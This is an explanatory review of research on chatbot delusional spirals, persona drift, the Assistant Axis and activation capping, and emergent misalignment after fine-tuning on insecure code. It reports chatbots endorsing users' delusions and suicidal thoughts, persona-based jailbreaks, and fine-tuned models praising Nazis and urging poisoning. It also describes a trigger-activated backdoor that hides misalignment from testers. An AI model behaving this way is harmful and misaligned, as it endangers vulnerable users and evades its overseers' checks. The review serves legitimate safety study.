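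These figures are counts of signs in text, not diagnoses. OpenAI warns that when a condition is this rare, even an accurate detector can flag more healthy people than ill ones. The figures also don't show what ChatGPT contributed, since people develop psychosis without a chatbot and may write to one while they are ill.

Clinical evidence is still limited. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study from one large medical centre, where 61% of the cases involved people in their first episode of psychosis. Chatbots may have helped to start the illness, or people at this stage may be more likely to confide in a chatbot and believe it. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) concludes that nobody can yet tell which cases chatbots caused, which they worsened, and which merely coincided with their use.

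Lawsuits make stronger claims, which courts have yet to test. Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026) reports that Michael Lines sued OpenAI in July 2026. Lines alleges that weeks of exchanges with ChatGPT drove him into a religious mania that nearly killed him, and his logs show that ChatGPT persisted after he told it he feared he was delusional. Such logs can establish what the chatbot wrote, but it is much harder to establish that he would have stayed well without it.

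Researchers could measure the effect on a population by comparing rates of illness among similar people who used different models, or the same model before and after an update. They would need usage records that only the companies have. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers.

### OpenAI's fixes and the end of GPT-4o

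OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on 26 August, acknowledged that the company's safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but give an unsafe answer many messages later. The post did not explain what changes inside the model. Microsoft had noticed the same problem with long conversations in Bing two and a half years earlier, but its five-turn limit was hardly practical for ChatGPT, which people now used for long projects.

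OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in August and said later that month that it gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. In October, OpenAI reported that this first version of GPT-5 had behaved as intended only 27% of the time in an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations. An updated version scored 92%. Clinicians who compared the update with GPT-4o on similar material found 39% fewer undesirable answers. This is a smaller gain than the automated scores might suggest, but those scores compared the update with the first version of GPT-5 rather than with GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

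OpenAI also reported over 95% reliability in longer conversations, but it listed that result under self-harm and suicide, so it can't be taken as evidence about delusions. The same applies to the gains in OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), where safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI had also started giving the model short notes on safety-relevant facts from a user's earlier conversations, but it limited this work to self-harm and harm to others.

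GPT-4o was hard to remove. OpenAI withdrew it on 7 August 2025, and Lopez describes users grieving as if a friend or lover had died. They campaigned for its return, and OpenAI restored it within days. The company retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* cites a report in The Verge that posts linked to the spiral movement then dropped sharply. The drop fits Lopez's view that GPT-4o produced these personas more readily than other models. But she had already seen the activity decline in August 2025, and people can stop posting without changing their beliefs.

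### Testing newer models on long delusional histories

Nicholls and colleagues tested whether a long conversation history makes a model more likely to support a delusion. In September 2025, one of them held a 116-turn conversation with ChatGPT while playing "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who gradually becomes convinced that reality is a computer simulation. The chatbot took the name Anima, claimed to be becoming conscious and helped Lee keep a log of evidence. It was running GPT-5 Instant, and OpenAI had already promoted GPT-5 as less sycophantic than GPT-4o.

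The researchers then gave five models the same test messages, preceded by none of this conversation, its first 50 turns or all of it. Each model received Anima's lines as if it had written them. In one message, Lee proposed cutting off his family, and in another he asked about stopping his psychiatric medication. Human raters who didn't know which model had written an answer scored it from 0 to 3 on several kinds of risky and protective behaviour.

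GPT-4o's average risk score was 0.77 without the conversation history, 1.50 with half of it and 2.12 with all of it. It denied having emotions or consciousness when it had no history, but described itself as "an emergent mind" when it had the full history. Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier with more history, while Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 with none. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant averaged only 0.26 and 0.12, and they behaved more protectively as the history grew. They often used the relationship with Lee to support an intervention, for instance by taking responsibility for earlier mistakes.

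A long delusional conversation therefore doesn't necessarily lead a model to go along with the delusions. The evidence is limited, however, because the test used a single invented user and, apart from a few spot checks, collected only one answer from each model to each message.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on real conversations. It used 589 excerpts of up to about 20 messages from 18 people's chat logs, selected because the original chatbot had shown a harmful behaviour. At each user message, the model being tested wrote the next reply. The test then returned to the original transcript for the following message, so the model's replies never affected the rest of the conversation. GPT-5.1 judged whether each reply showed the harmful behaviour.

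| Source of the replies | Delusional behaviour | Relationship behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 86.2% | 67.0% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% | 7.1% |

The delusional category includes endorsing a user's delusion, and the relationship category includes expressing romantic interest. OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, but newer and larger models were not always better. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 32.3% for delusional behaviour, and Claude Opus 4.7 showed relationship behaviour twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In earlier work, the judge's labels matched human labels 77.9% of the time, so small differences mean little.

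When the researchers put more of the original conversation before some excerpts, delusional behaviour became more common and GPT-5.4 discouraged violence less often. With 350 extra messages, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of cases where a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%.

This seems to conflict with the finding that GPT-5.2 Instant became more protective, but the models, scoring methods and conversation histories differ. Lee's conversation escalates steadily and contains clear warning signs, whereas hundreds of messages from a real person's log may include much that looks harmless. A model could learn to recognise the first kind of history and still be misled by the second. Giving one model both kinds at equal lengths would test this.

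### Corrections that do not last

During Small's evening at the beach, the chatbot briefly admitted that the meeting wasn't real, then became Solara again. In the test by Nicholls and colleagues, the conversation's history similarly influenced GPT-4o. With no history, the model could resist some of Lee's delusional reasoning. With the full history, when Lee wondered whether he was unwell, it assured him that the glitches he had noticed were real. The model was the same both times, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the difference.

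One possible explanation is that a model conditions on its own earlier agreement. After dozens of replies accepting a claim, another acceptance is a likely continuation, and a single correction adds only a little text against it. Mehta and colleagues found that chatbots' earlier messages strongly predict their later ones, which fits this explanation. However, their analysis left out corrections, and long conversations accumulate more than agreement, including the user's own messages, a shared vocabulary and an emotional tone.

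*DelusionEval* partly checks this by adjusting for how often the chatbot's earlier replies had already shown the behaviour being measured. After that adjustment, an extra 100 messages was still associated with a rise of about 4 percentage points in delusional behaviour and 6 points in relationship behaviour. Earlier agreement, at least as measured there, therefore does not fully explain the effect of length. A more direct test would be to rewrite the assistant's past replies to be neutral, leave the user's messages unchanged, and see whether a correction then lasts.

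### Which explanation fits best

Training for approval explains the April flattery well. Jared Moore, who led two of the Stanford studies, explained delusional spirals in a similar way, telling Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that developers train chatbots to be too enthusiastic. But flattering people and accepting their delusions are partly separate behaviors. Nicholls and colleagues tested the original GPT-4o release of May 2024, which came before the most sycophantic updates. It scored 1.00 out of 3 for praising the user but 2.13 for accepting delusional premises. The tendency to accept delusions was therefore present a year before the spirals became common, and later training may have made it worse. Lopez suspects an update of 27 March 2025, because it came just before the sharp increase. OpenAI's post-mortems cover only the late April update.

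Memory is another possible cause. In Bing, starting a new topic cleared the context, including the Sydney persona. On 10 April 2025, ChatGPT became able to draw on past chats, which could carry a persona's name and beliefs into a new conversation. In *Spiralware*, Pollak thinks that a memory update and GPT-4o's peak sycophancy together likely set off the spirals. Lopez found that users also credited memory, but the increase in cases had started before the feature's release. OpenAI reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but said it had no evidence of a broad effect.

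Models endorsed delusions in the replay tests without memory, so memory isn't necessary, but it may still add to the problem. When Moore and colleagues reran GPT-4o on the old conversations, it showed delusional behaviour much less often than in the original transcripts. Some of that gap comes from selection, since they had picked excerpts in which the chatbot behaved badly, and a second attempt would usually look better. The rest could come from memory, system prompts or a different version of GPT-4o, none of which the replay reproduced. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), researchers almost never test the chat apps that people use.

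Users steer some of these conversations. Seeds are meant to do this, and people often expressed romantic interest before the chatbot did. In Mehta and colleagues' analysis, however, a statistical model with the user as the main driver fitted the logs poorly. Steering also can't explain why Grok 4.1 Fast supported delusions in reply to a first message when GPT-5.2 Instant did not support them in reply to the same message. The user's messages affect which character appears, but training determines how readily the model supports what the user says.

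None of this explains why so many of the characters wrote about spirals, recursion and awakening. Lopez found users who were upset when insights they had thought were their own appeared in other people's posts, which suggests that the model was supplying much of the content. The obvious source is its training text, which would include mystical writing and fiction about machines that become conscious. Anthropic's Claude models have drifted into similar spiritual talk, so the tendency isn't unique to OpenAI's data. Posts by spiral personas may have entered the training data of later models, as some of their manifestos were meant to, but they can't have caused the first wave.

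Nobody outside OpenAI can check what GPT-4o learned from such text. The Stanford team and Nicholls and colleagues worked from the chatbots' written answers, and Lu and colleagues measured drift in activations, but in open models. OpenAI could train two otherwise identical models, one without the mystical material, and put both through the same long conversations. If both produced a Solara but only the model trained on the mystical material wrote about spirals, the training text would explain the character's vocabulary but not its willingness to agree.

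## Measuring drift from inside: the Assistant Axis experiments

Outsiders can't examine GPT-4o's activations, but they can download other chatbots and record their activations during a conversation. In January 2026, Lu and colleagues studied Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B this way. They found a direction in the activations that tracks how close a model is to the Assistant persona. They then tracked the models' positions along this direction during simulated conversations and tested a way to keep them from moving too far from that persona.

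### Building the axis

For each of the 275 roles, each model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, giving 1,200 answers per role. The researchers wrote questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how the model viewed people who take credit for others' work. A judge model sorted the answers into those that fully took on the role, those that partly did so while still mentioning being an AI, and those that didn't. The researchers dropped the last group and averaged the activations separately for each role's fully and partly played answers, usually at the model's middle layer. This gave between 377 and 463 averages, or role vectors, for each model.

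To find the main differences among these vectors, they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among roles. The first direction was very similar in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and sea monsters at the other. Gemma's third direction had almost nothing in common with those of the other two models.

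Lu and colleagues also asked the same questions without assigning a role. On the first direction, the average answer lay only 3% of the way in from one end of the range of roles, while on the next nine it lay much nearer the middle. The first direction therefore seemed to measure similarity to the Assistant. To measure this similarity directly, they defined the Assistant Axis by subtraction:

Assistant Axis = mean activation of Assistant answers − mean of the fully played role vectors

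A higher projection onto this axis means a more Assistant-like answer. At the middle layer, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first principal component, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Lu and colleagues recommend the subtraction method for other models, because the first principal component in those models might capture something else.

Steering showed that the axis affects behaviour. Models normally play a lawyer or an economist while still describing themselves as AI. When the researchers steered Qwen away from the Assistant, it claimed to be an economist born in São Paulo. Stronger steering gave Llama and Gemma a mystical, theatrical style. Steering base models towards the Assistant made them more likely to describe themselves as therapists or consultants and less likely to mention a spiritual purpose.

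This suggests one reason why so many users of GPT-4o met characters who wrote like prophets. If GPT-4o has a similar axis, a conversation that moves it away from the Assistant may also move it towards mystical characters. But the mystical style appeared in other models under strong artificial steering, and Qwen more often invented a human life story. The axis also leaves out most of what happens inside a model, since all the persona directions together accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations in ordinary chat answers.

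### Which conversations drift

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play the users. The conversations covered coding help, writing help, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. For each of these four kinds, the researchers wrote five user profiles and generated 20 topics per profile, which made 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The chatbots had no system prompt. At each turn, the researchers averaged the chatbot's activations over its answer and projected the result onto the axis.

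The chatbots drifted slightly in coding and writing conversations but stayed within the Assistant's usual range. They drifted much further in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This pattern held for all three chatbots and all three simulated users. The answers were least Assistant-like after users pressed the model to reflect on itself, asked what its experiences felt like, requested a particular authorial voice or disclosed emotional distress. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near the Assistant.

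The pattern resembles the accounts of people who began with practical work and ended up with Solara or another mystical companion. However, a model played every user in the four-topic experiment. People checked that the transcripts read naturally, but a model playing a distressed person may escalate more steadily, or give up less easily, than a person would.

### Gradual drift and the latest message

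The average position in a therapy-like conversation falls over several turns. Another analysis by Lu and colleagues suggests that each answer's position depends largely on the user's latest message, rather than on a gradual weakening of the Assistant persona. For each chatbot, they converted 15,000 user messages into embeddings, vectors that represent a text's meaning, and used these to predict the position of the next answer on the axis. The latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in the change from the previous answer (R² of 0.10).

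A made-up example shows how both results can be true. Suppose an emotional message always puts the next answer at position 2, and a coding question always puts it at 8. An emotional message that follows a coding question moves the model by −6, while one that follows another emotional message doesn't move it. The message completely determines the position, but it is a poor predictor of the change unless the previous position is also known.

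Much of the gradual drift may therefore come from the conversation, with each answer shifting as the user's messages become more intimate or philosophical. Drift would then be easy to reverse, as it was in one case. Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play an information broker involved in insider trading, and its position on the axis dropped. Ordinary requests for explanations and advice brought it back to the Assistant's range. Qwen then refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns, although it had consistently complied with earlier ones. Sydney's sudden return to ordinary shopping advice when Kevin Roose asked about rakes looks similar.

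The earlier conversation can still matter. The latest message left 23–47% of the variation in position unexplained, and the message itself depends on what came before. A user who writes that the chatbot is "still hedging" is reacting to its previous answers. A cleaner experiment would use the same final message after different histories. Nicholls and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, whose answers became much riskier when the full delusional conversation came first. They scored answers rather than activations, so it is not known whether GPT-4o moved along such an axis or became more agreeable without moving.

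### Distance from the Assistant and harmful answers

A model can be far from the Assistant without doing harm. To test whether distance makes harm more likely, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to create 2,750 opening exchanges. They measured the model's position after each opening, then followed it with each of 440 harmful requests. Models rarely gave harmful answers when they were near the Assistant end, and did so more often the further the opening had moved them from it. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for about 15–27% of the variation in harm (the correlation squared).

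The roles "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. The axis therefore measures how far a model has moved from the Assistant but not what kind of character it has become. An alarm based on this measure alone would go off for a model writing a harmless ghost story. It might also miss the kind of flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a model update in April 2025, since a chatbot can praise a terrible idea in the voice of an ordinary assistant.

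### Fading attention to instructions

The axis measures drift but doesn't identify the computation that causes it. An older explanation concerns attention, the part of a model that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. In each unit of attention, called a head, the weights on all the earlier tokens add up to 1, so any weight on new text leaves less for the system prompt. If a head spread its weights evenly, a 200-token system prompt would receive half the total in a 400-token context and 5% in a 4,000-token one. Real models don't spread their attention evenly, but the total is still fixed.

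*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to a 2024 paper by Li and colleagues, who found that models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. Leins and colleagues tested whether reminders help. Four models played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day, in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. Judges regularly rated 18 symptoms, and the researchers measured how far the student's behaviour drifted.

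Repeating the whole persona description reduced drift by 35–38% compared with no reminder, while a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22–27%. Drift fell by 87% when a second model compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and wrote a specific correction.

Repeating the full description should have worked better if fading attention were the only cause. But each reminder stayed in the context for just one reply, and a model on the fixed schedule received only three, which left plenty of time to drift between them. The specific corrections also had a scoring advantage, because the model that wrote them was given ratings of the same 18 symptoms that determined the result.

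Fading attention to a system prompt can't explain the drift that Lu and colleagues measured, because their chatbots had no system prompt. Training builds the Assistant persona into the model's weights, so it doesn't depend on prompt text that later messages can outweigh, as an assigned character does. Attention may still matter in products such as Bing, where some rules were in the system prompt. It may also increase the influence of recent emotional messages, but to test that, researchers would have to measure or change the attention weights during such a conversation.

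### Drift in long coding sessions

Lu and colleagues found little drift in short coding conversations, but programmers now use models in sessions that last for hours. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 sessions donated by users of Claude Code and Codex CLI, tools in which a model edits files and runs commands for the user. The sessions ranged from 28 to 2,484 user turns, and most were software work.

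At various points, Ding and colleagues copied the context, told the model to set the coding task aside, and asked it something personal, such as its favourite programming language. They then discarded the copy so the question couldn't affect later measurements. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length and turn structure. A judge scored each answer from 0 (a complete departure from the usual assistant style) to 3 (no departure). The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after real work.

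The change was usually mild. After filler, a model might write that it had no preferences, and after a coding session it might choose Python. In one session of 1,242 turns, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.83, and Claude Opus 4.1 had a gap close to zero. All 23 models received a session written by Claude, so some of the change may have come from picking up another model's style.

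Across the 57 sessions, the gap was already present at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly afterwards. It also persisted through compaction, in which the tool replaces older parts of the session with a summary; the average change over 169 compactions was only −0.03. Shuffled text and text from unrelated sessions had about the same effect as the real history. The drift therefore seems to depend on the kind of text in the context and doesn't build up with each turn.

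Ding and colleagues' result supports the view that long conversations needn't wear a persona down gradually. It also shows that the latest message isn't the only influence, because answers to the same final question differed depending on whether it followed filler or real work. The result doesn't directly contradict Lu and colleagues' finding about coding, because they measured activations while the model was helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work with a personal question.

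The size of the effect is much less certain. Across all sessions, the main judge found an average gap of 0.165 on the 0-to-3 scale, but five judges disagreed about whether the average was above or below zero, though they agreed on which models changed more. A simpler check, which counted hedges, stated preferences and other text features, also found a shift in the session that Ding and colleagues examined most closely. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 almost none, so newer models don't all drift less.

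Naming a favourite programming language is harmless, but there were some practical problems. After the long session, Anthropic's models more often ignored an instruction to output only a single command, and several other companies' models wrote much longer answers. Ding and colleagues don't claim that an inner persona has changed. Steering along one direction inside a model didn't restore the judge's score.

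Inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens did restore the usual style in nearly all the models. The exchange reminded the model that it was an AI without preferences and showed it a correctly formatted command. The reminder makes this result less impressive, because it gives the model much of the answer that the judge checks for. On other formatting tasks, the exchange worked no better than a similarly structured one that didn't mention the persona.

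### A formula for tipping points

Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, have proposed a formula to predict when a model will switch from acceptable to harmful output. They introduced it in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), which analyses a single attention head, much as a physicist might study one atom to understand a solid. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) applies the idea to small models that run offline on phones. Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* reports that the journal *Patterns* published their study on 8 October 2026.

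The fullest tests come from Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*. They represent the conversation so far by its average activations, C. They then choose six acceptable phrases, such as "The Earth is round", and six unacceptable ones, such as "The Earth is flat", and call the average activations of the two sets B and D. The dot in the formula stands for the same multiply-and-add calculation as in a projection. If C·D is larger than C·B, the formula predicts unacceptable output immediately. If C·D is smaller, the model starts with acceptable output, and the prediction depends on B and D:

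- If B·D is smaller than B·B, acceptable phrases keep leading to more acceptable phrases, and the model never switches.
- If B·D is larger than B·B, each acceptable phrase brings the model closer to the unacceptable ones, and it switches after about n* phrases.

The formula for n* is:

n* = [C·(D − B)] / [B·(B − D)] × exp(B·(C − B))

For example, let B = (1, 0), D = (1.5, 1) and C = (1, −2). Then C·(D − B) = 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so the output starts out acceptable. Because B·(B − D) = −0.5 and B·(C − B) = 0, the formula gives n* = (−1.5)/(−0.5) × 1 = 3. The model should produce three acceptable phrases before the first unacceptable one.

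Johnson and Huo tested the formula on seven models with between 124 million and 12 billion weights, using questions about a flat Earth, vaccines and hurting people. It correctly predicted whether the switch came immediately or later in 19 of 21 cases, or 18 of 19 excluding two borderline ones. A prediction did not need the right value of n* to count as correct. Johnson and Huo compared the result with a 50% chance of guessing correctly, but if one outcome was more common, always guessing it would do better than that.

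The test also provides little evidence about the Assistant persona. The experiments used GPT-2, Pythia and OPT, which are base models without a trained assistant character. A switch from "round" to "flat" changes the claim a text makes but not necessarily who seems to be making it. Someone must also choose the acceptable and unacceptable phrases in advance, and the method has trouble with negation because a phrase and its denial share most of their words. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) extends the theory to many layers but still simplifies each layer to one attention head.

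For longer conversations, Johnson and Huo analysed 207,443 chatbot messages from the Stanford logs of people harmed by delusional spirals. The share of earlier messages with undesirable content was the best predictor of whether the next message would have it, with an odds ratio of 4.7. The odds ratio for such content in the user's previous message was 2.7. Conversation length had an odds ratio of 1.04, which was not statistically distinguishable from no effect.

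Johnson and Huo's claim that no competing account predicts this pattern is hard to accept. In a conversation that concerns a delusion throughout, earlier delusional messages will predict later ones even if neither causes the other. A model that continues its own earlier agreement would also produce much of the pattern. The regression tests a consequence of the theory rather than the mechanism, because it used message labels and did not measure B, C or D inside the chatbots.

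The finding about length also conflicts with *DelusionEval*, where longer excerpts were associated with more delusional behaviour even after researchers adjusted for earlier behaviour. One analysis used the chatbots' original replies and the other used new replies from different models, which may explain the conflict.

Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which Johnson and Huo asked the same models the same questions about vaccines, hurting people and self-harm in two different orders. Every answer was undesirable in one order and acceptable in the other. This is good evidence that earlier exchanges affect later answers, although theories based on a model's tendency to continue its own answers would also predict an order effect.

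### Keeping a model near the Assistant

Steering a model towards the Assistant all the time can reduce harmful answers, but it risks damaging useful ones. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which changes the activations only when their projection onto the axis falls below a set level, τ. The rule is:

h ← h − v·min(⟨h,v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h,v⟩ is the projection of h onto v, and τ is the minimum projection allowed, though the method is called a cap. Suppose v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), h = (1, 7, 3) and τ = 5. The projection is 0.6 + 0 + 2.4 = 3, which is 2 below τ, so min(3 − 5, 0) = −2. Subtracting −2 times v means adding 2v, so the activations become (2.2, 7, 4.6) and their projection is 1.32 + 3.68 = 5. If the projection had been 6, min(6 − 5, 0) would have been 0 and the activations would not have changed.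 Lambert specifies that v must have length 1, because otherwise the correction would not bring the projection to τ.

To choose the floor, the researchers tried four levels based on the projections of 912,000 earlier answers. The best compromise was the 25th percentile, which was close to the Assistant's average. A floor near the average would also adjust many ordinary answers that fall below it, although Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, describes the method as a light touch that leaves most behaviour alone. Capping a single layer had too little effect, so the researchers capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the later part of each model. They did not report capping results for Gemma.

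The researchers tested capping on persona-based jailbreaks, which are prompts that tell a model to play a character who would comply with harmful requests. Without capping, these attacks produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, across 1,100 combinations of prompt and request. The same requests without a jailbreak produced them 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% according to the paper, and by roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary.

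A 60% reduction from those starting rates would still leave harmful answers to about 26–35% of the attacks. Capping therefore blocks many persona-based jailbreaks but does not restore the model's normal level of safety. Some harmful answers may come from a character that remains close to the Assistant, or from parts of the model that this axis doesn't capture.

The models kept their scores on tests of instruction-following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU Pro), mathematics (GSM8k) and emotional intelligence (EQ-Bench), and a few settings raised some scores slightly. Lu and colleagues included EQ-Bench because they suspected that capping might weaken social skills. They did not test fiction or harmless role play, where a model is supposed to move away from the Assistant and the method seems most likely to do damage. They also used the jailbreak and ability tests to choose the best setting,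 so results on new tests could be somewhat worse.

Capping also helped in replays of conversations that had gone wrong. In one, a simulated user came to believe that Qwen was becoming conscious, and Qwen encouraged the belief even after the user mentioned worried relatives. In others, Qwen presented itself as an isolated user's only companion, and Llama endorsed a user's suicidal thoughts. With capping, Qwen responded more cautiously to the claims about consciousness, both models suggested contact with other people, and Llama identified the suicidal messages as signs of serious distress.

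The researchers changed the chatbot's position on the axis in these replays but kept the user's messages the same. This makes the replays better evidence than the earlier correlations that position on the axis contributes to the harm. But a real user would have responded differently to a more cautious chatbot, perhaps by calming down or pushing harder. The researchers also replayed too few conversations to show how often capping would work.

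### Later work and possible use in products

Other researchers have begun to build similar measures. *Many Are My Names* (2026) constructs an axis from the Assistant towards other personas, using 40 neutral prompts that either could answer. It also corrects for the fact that changing any direction that points partly along the axis will move the model along it, even if that direction has no special role in producing personas. The paper supports the usefulness of the measurement, but it doesn't repeat the drift or capping experiments.

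Research on fine-tuned models suggests that a single axis misses much of how personas change. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that changes in how a model represents the Assistant and other personas can be more complex than a uniform shift. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares a persona direction in the base and chat versions of a model. Their similarity was about 0.80 on the usual measure but only 0.31 after correcting for activations that vary much more in some directions than in others. That work concerns a malicious persona, not the Assistant Axis, but the same correction would be a useful check on the similarities Lu and colleagues report.

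*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) adapts capping to keep a steered model writing coherent English while it describes a hidden behaviour. Anthropic and the interpretability platform Neuronpedia offer a public demo that compares a standard model with a capped one. Anthropic's announcement mentions no product that uses the method, and Lu and colleagues describe putting capping into production as an open challenge.

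None of the three models tested was among the most advanced, and none used step-by-step reasoning in the experiments. A company has access to its own model's activations, so it could measure the axis and set a floor for that model. It would then have to decide when to relax the floor for users who want a story, a poem or a harmless character.

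## Insecure code: how narrow fine-tuning made models broadly malicious

Activation capping pulls a model back towards an Assistant persona that its weights still contain, but fine-tuning changes those weights. In early 2025, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with hidden security flaws, and it became malicious in conversations that had nothing to do with code. It praised Nazis, gave bored users dangerous advice and wrote that AIs should enslave humans. This was the first reported case of emergent misalignment.

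### Six thousand pieces of bad code

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, found the effect by accident. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they were studying whether models can report habits they picked up in training. They had fine-tuned models to prefer gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50. The models then described their approach to decisions as "bold" and "risk-seeking", although the training data never used words like "risk".

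For the next test, the team adapted an existing dataset into 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asked for ordinary code, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant's reply contained a security vulnerability. The user hadn't asked for the vulnerability, and the assistant didn't mention it. After training on these examples, the model rated the security of its own code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at 40.

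That second score made the researchers curious. The model refused to give them a napalm recipe, so they tried harmless, open-ended questions. When they asked the model for a wish, its answer was to kill humans who were dangerous to it. It advised a user who was fed up with their husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. Fortune (2025) reported that fine-tuned models suggested a large dose of sleeping pills as a cure for boredom and called Hitler a "misunderstood genius". When the researchers asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, the model listed leading Nazis and gave detailed reasons for each.

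*Nature* published the study in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. Nature Asia reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions about 20% of the time, up from 0% before fine-tuning. It was still unclear how the behaviour spreads from one task to others, according to Nature Asia.

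On a larger set of 48 questions, the misalignment rate was only 5.9%. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* explains that the researchers fixed this set in advance, but picked the eight questions behind the 20% figure after seeing which ones produced interesting behaviour. The lower figure is therefore a fairer estimate for questions of this kind. Neither figure estimates how often the model would misbehave in everyday use, where most people make more specific requests.

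The effect also varied between models. GPT-3.5 Turbo became misaligned less often than GPT-4o, and the smaller GPT-4o mini didn't become misaligned unless the researchers asked it for code. Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct showed the effect too. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* reports a higher rate, about 50%, for the later GPT-4.1.

Evans suggests a reason for the variation between models in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. To learn that the assistant in the examples is malicious, a model has to spot the vulnerability and understand that an inexperienced user may run the code without noticing it. Weaker models may miss one of these steps, though Evans says this probably doesn't explain all the variation. Even the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave normal answers most of the time, and he describes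 it as a mixture of the old helpful persona and several misaligned ones.

### What the controls rule out

To test whether fine-tuning on any code would damage a model's good behaviour, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on nearly the same dataset with the vulnerabilities removed. The misalignment disappeared, so the flaws in the code were needed to cause it.

The misalignment also depended on the context in which the assistant wrote the flawed code. In another version of the dataset, the user asked for vulnerable code for a computer security class. The assistant still wrote insecure code, but most of the misalignment went away, though later tests found that some could return under particular prompts. The two datasets differ mainly in what they imply about the assistant, since giving insecure code to an unsuspecting beginner is a kind of betrayal, while giving it to a student who asked for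 an example is helpful.

The team also compared the insecure-code model with jailbroken models, fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. According to Quanta Magazine, the jailbroken models gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often, which suggests that emergent misalignment is more than a loss of refusals. The insecure-code model had also refused to provide the napalm recipe, so a model can become malicious while still refusing some dangerous requests.

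The effect also appeared without code. The researchers fine-tuned models on numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, 911 and 1488 (a neo-Nazi code). When they asked one of these models how to make money quickly, it recommended scamming, stealing and lying. The training examples contained no harmful act and deceived nobody, so betrayal of the user alone does not easily explain the result. Both datasets fit a broader explanation, that the model learns what sort of speaker would produce such text.

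In a last variation, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The model gave misaligned answers to other questions when the trigger was present but otherwise behaved normally. This rules out a general breakdown of the model's good behaviour, because the Assistant persona was still available without the trigger. Someone who tests such a model without knowing its trigger may therefore find nothing wrong.

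### Bad advice and a very small change in the weights

Insecure code is a fairly weak way to cause the effect. Researchers at Imperial College London fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports, and Quanta Magazine reports that these models gave malicious answers 40% of the time. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reported that the answers were also more coherent, at 99% compared with 67% for earlier insecure-code training. They found the effect in a model with only half a billion weights.

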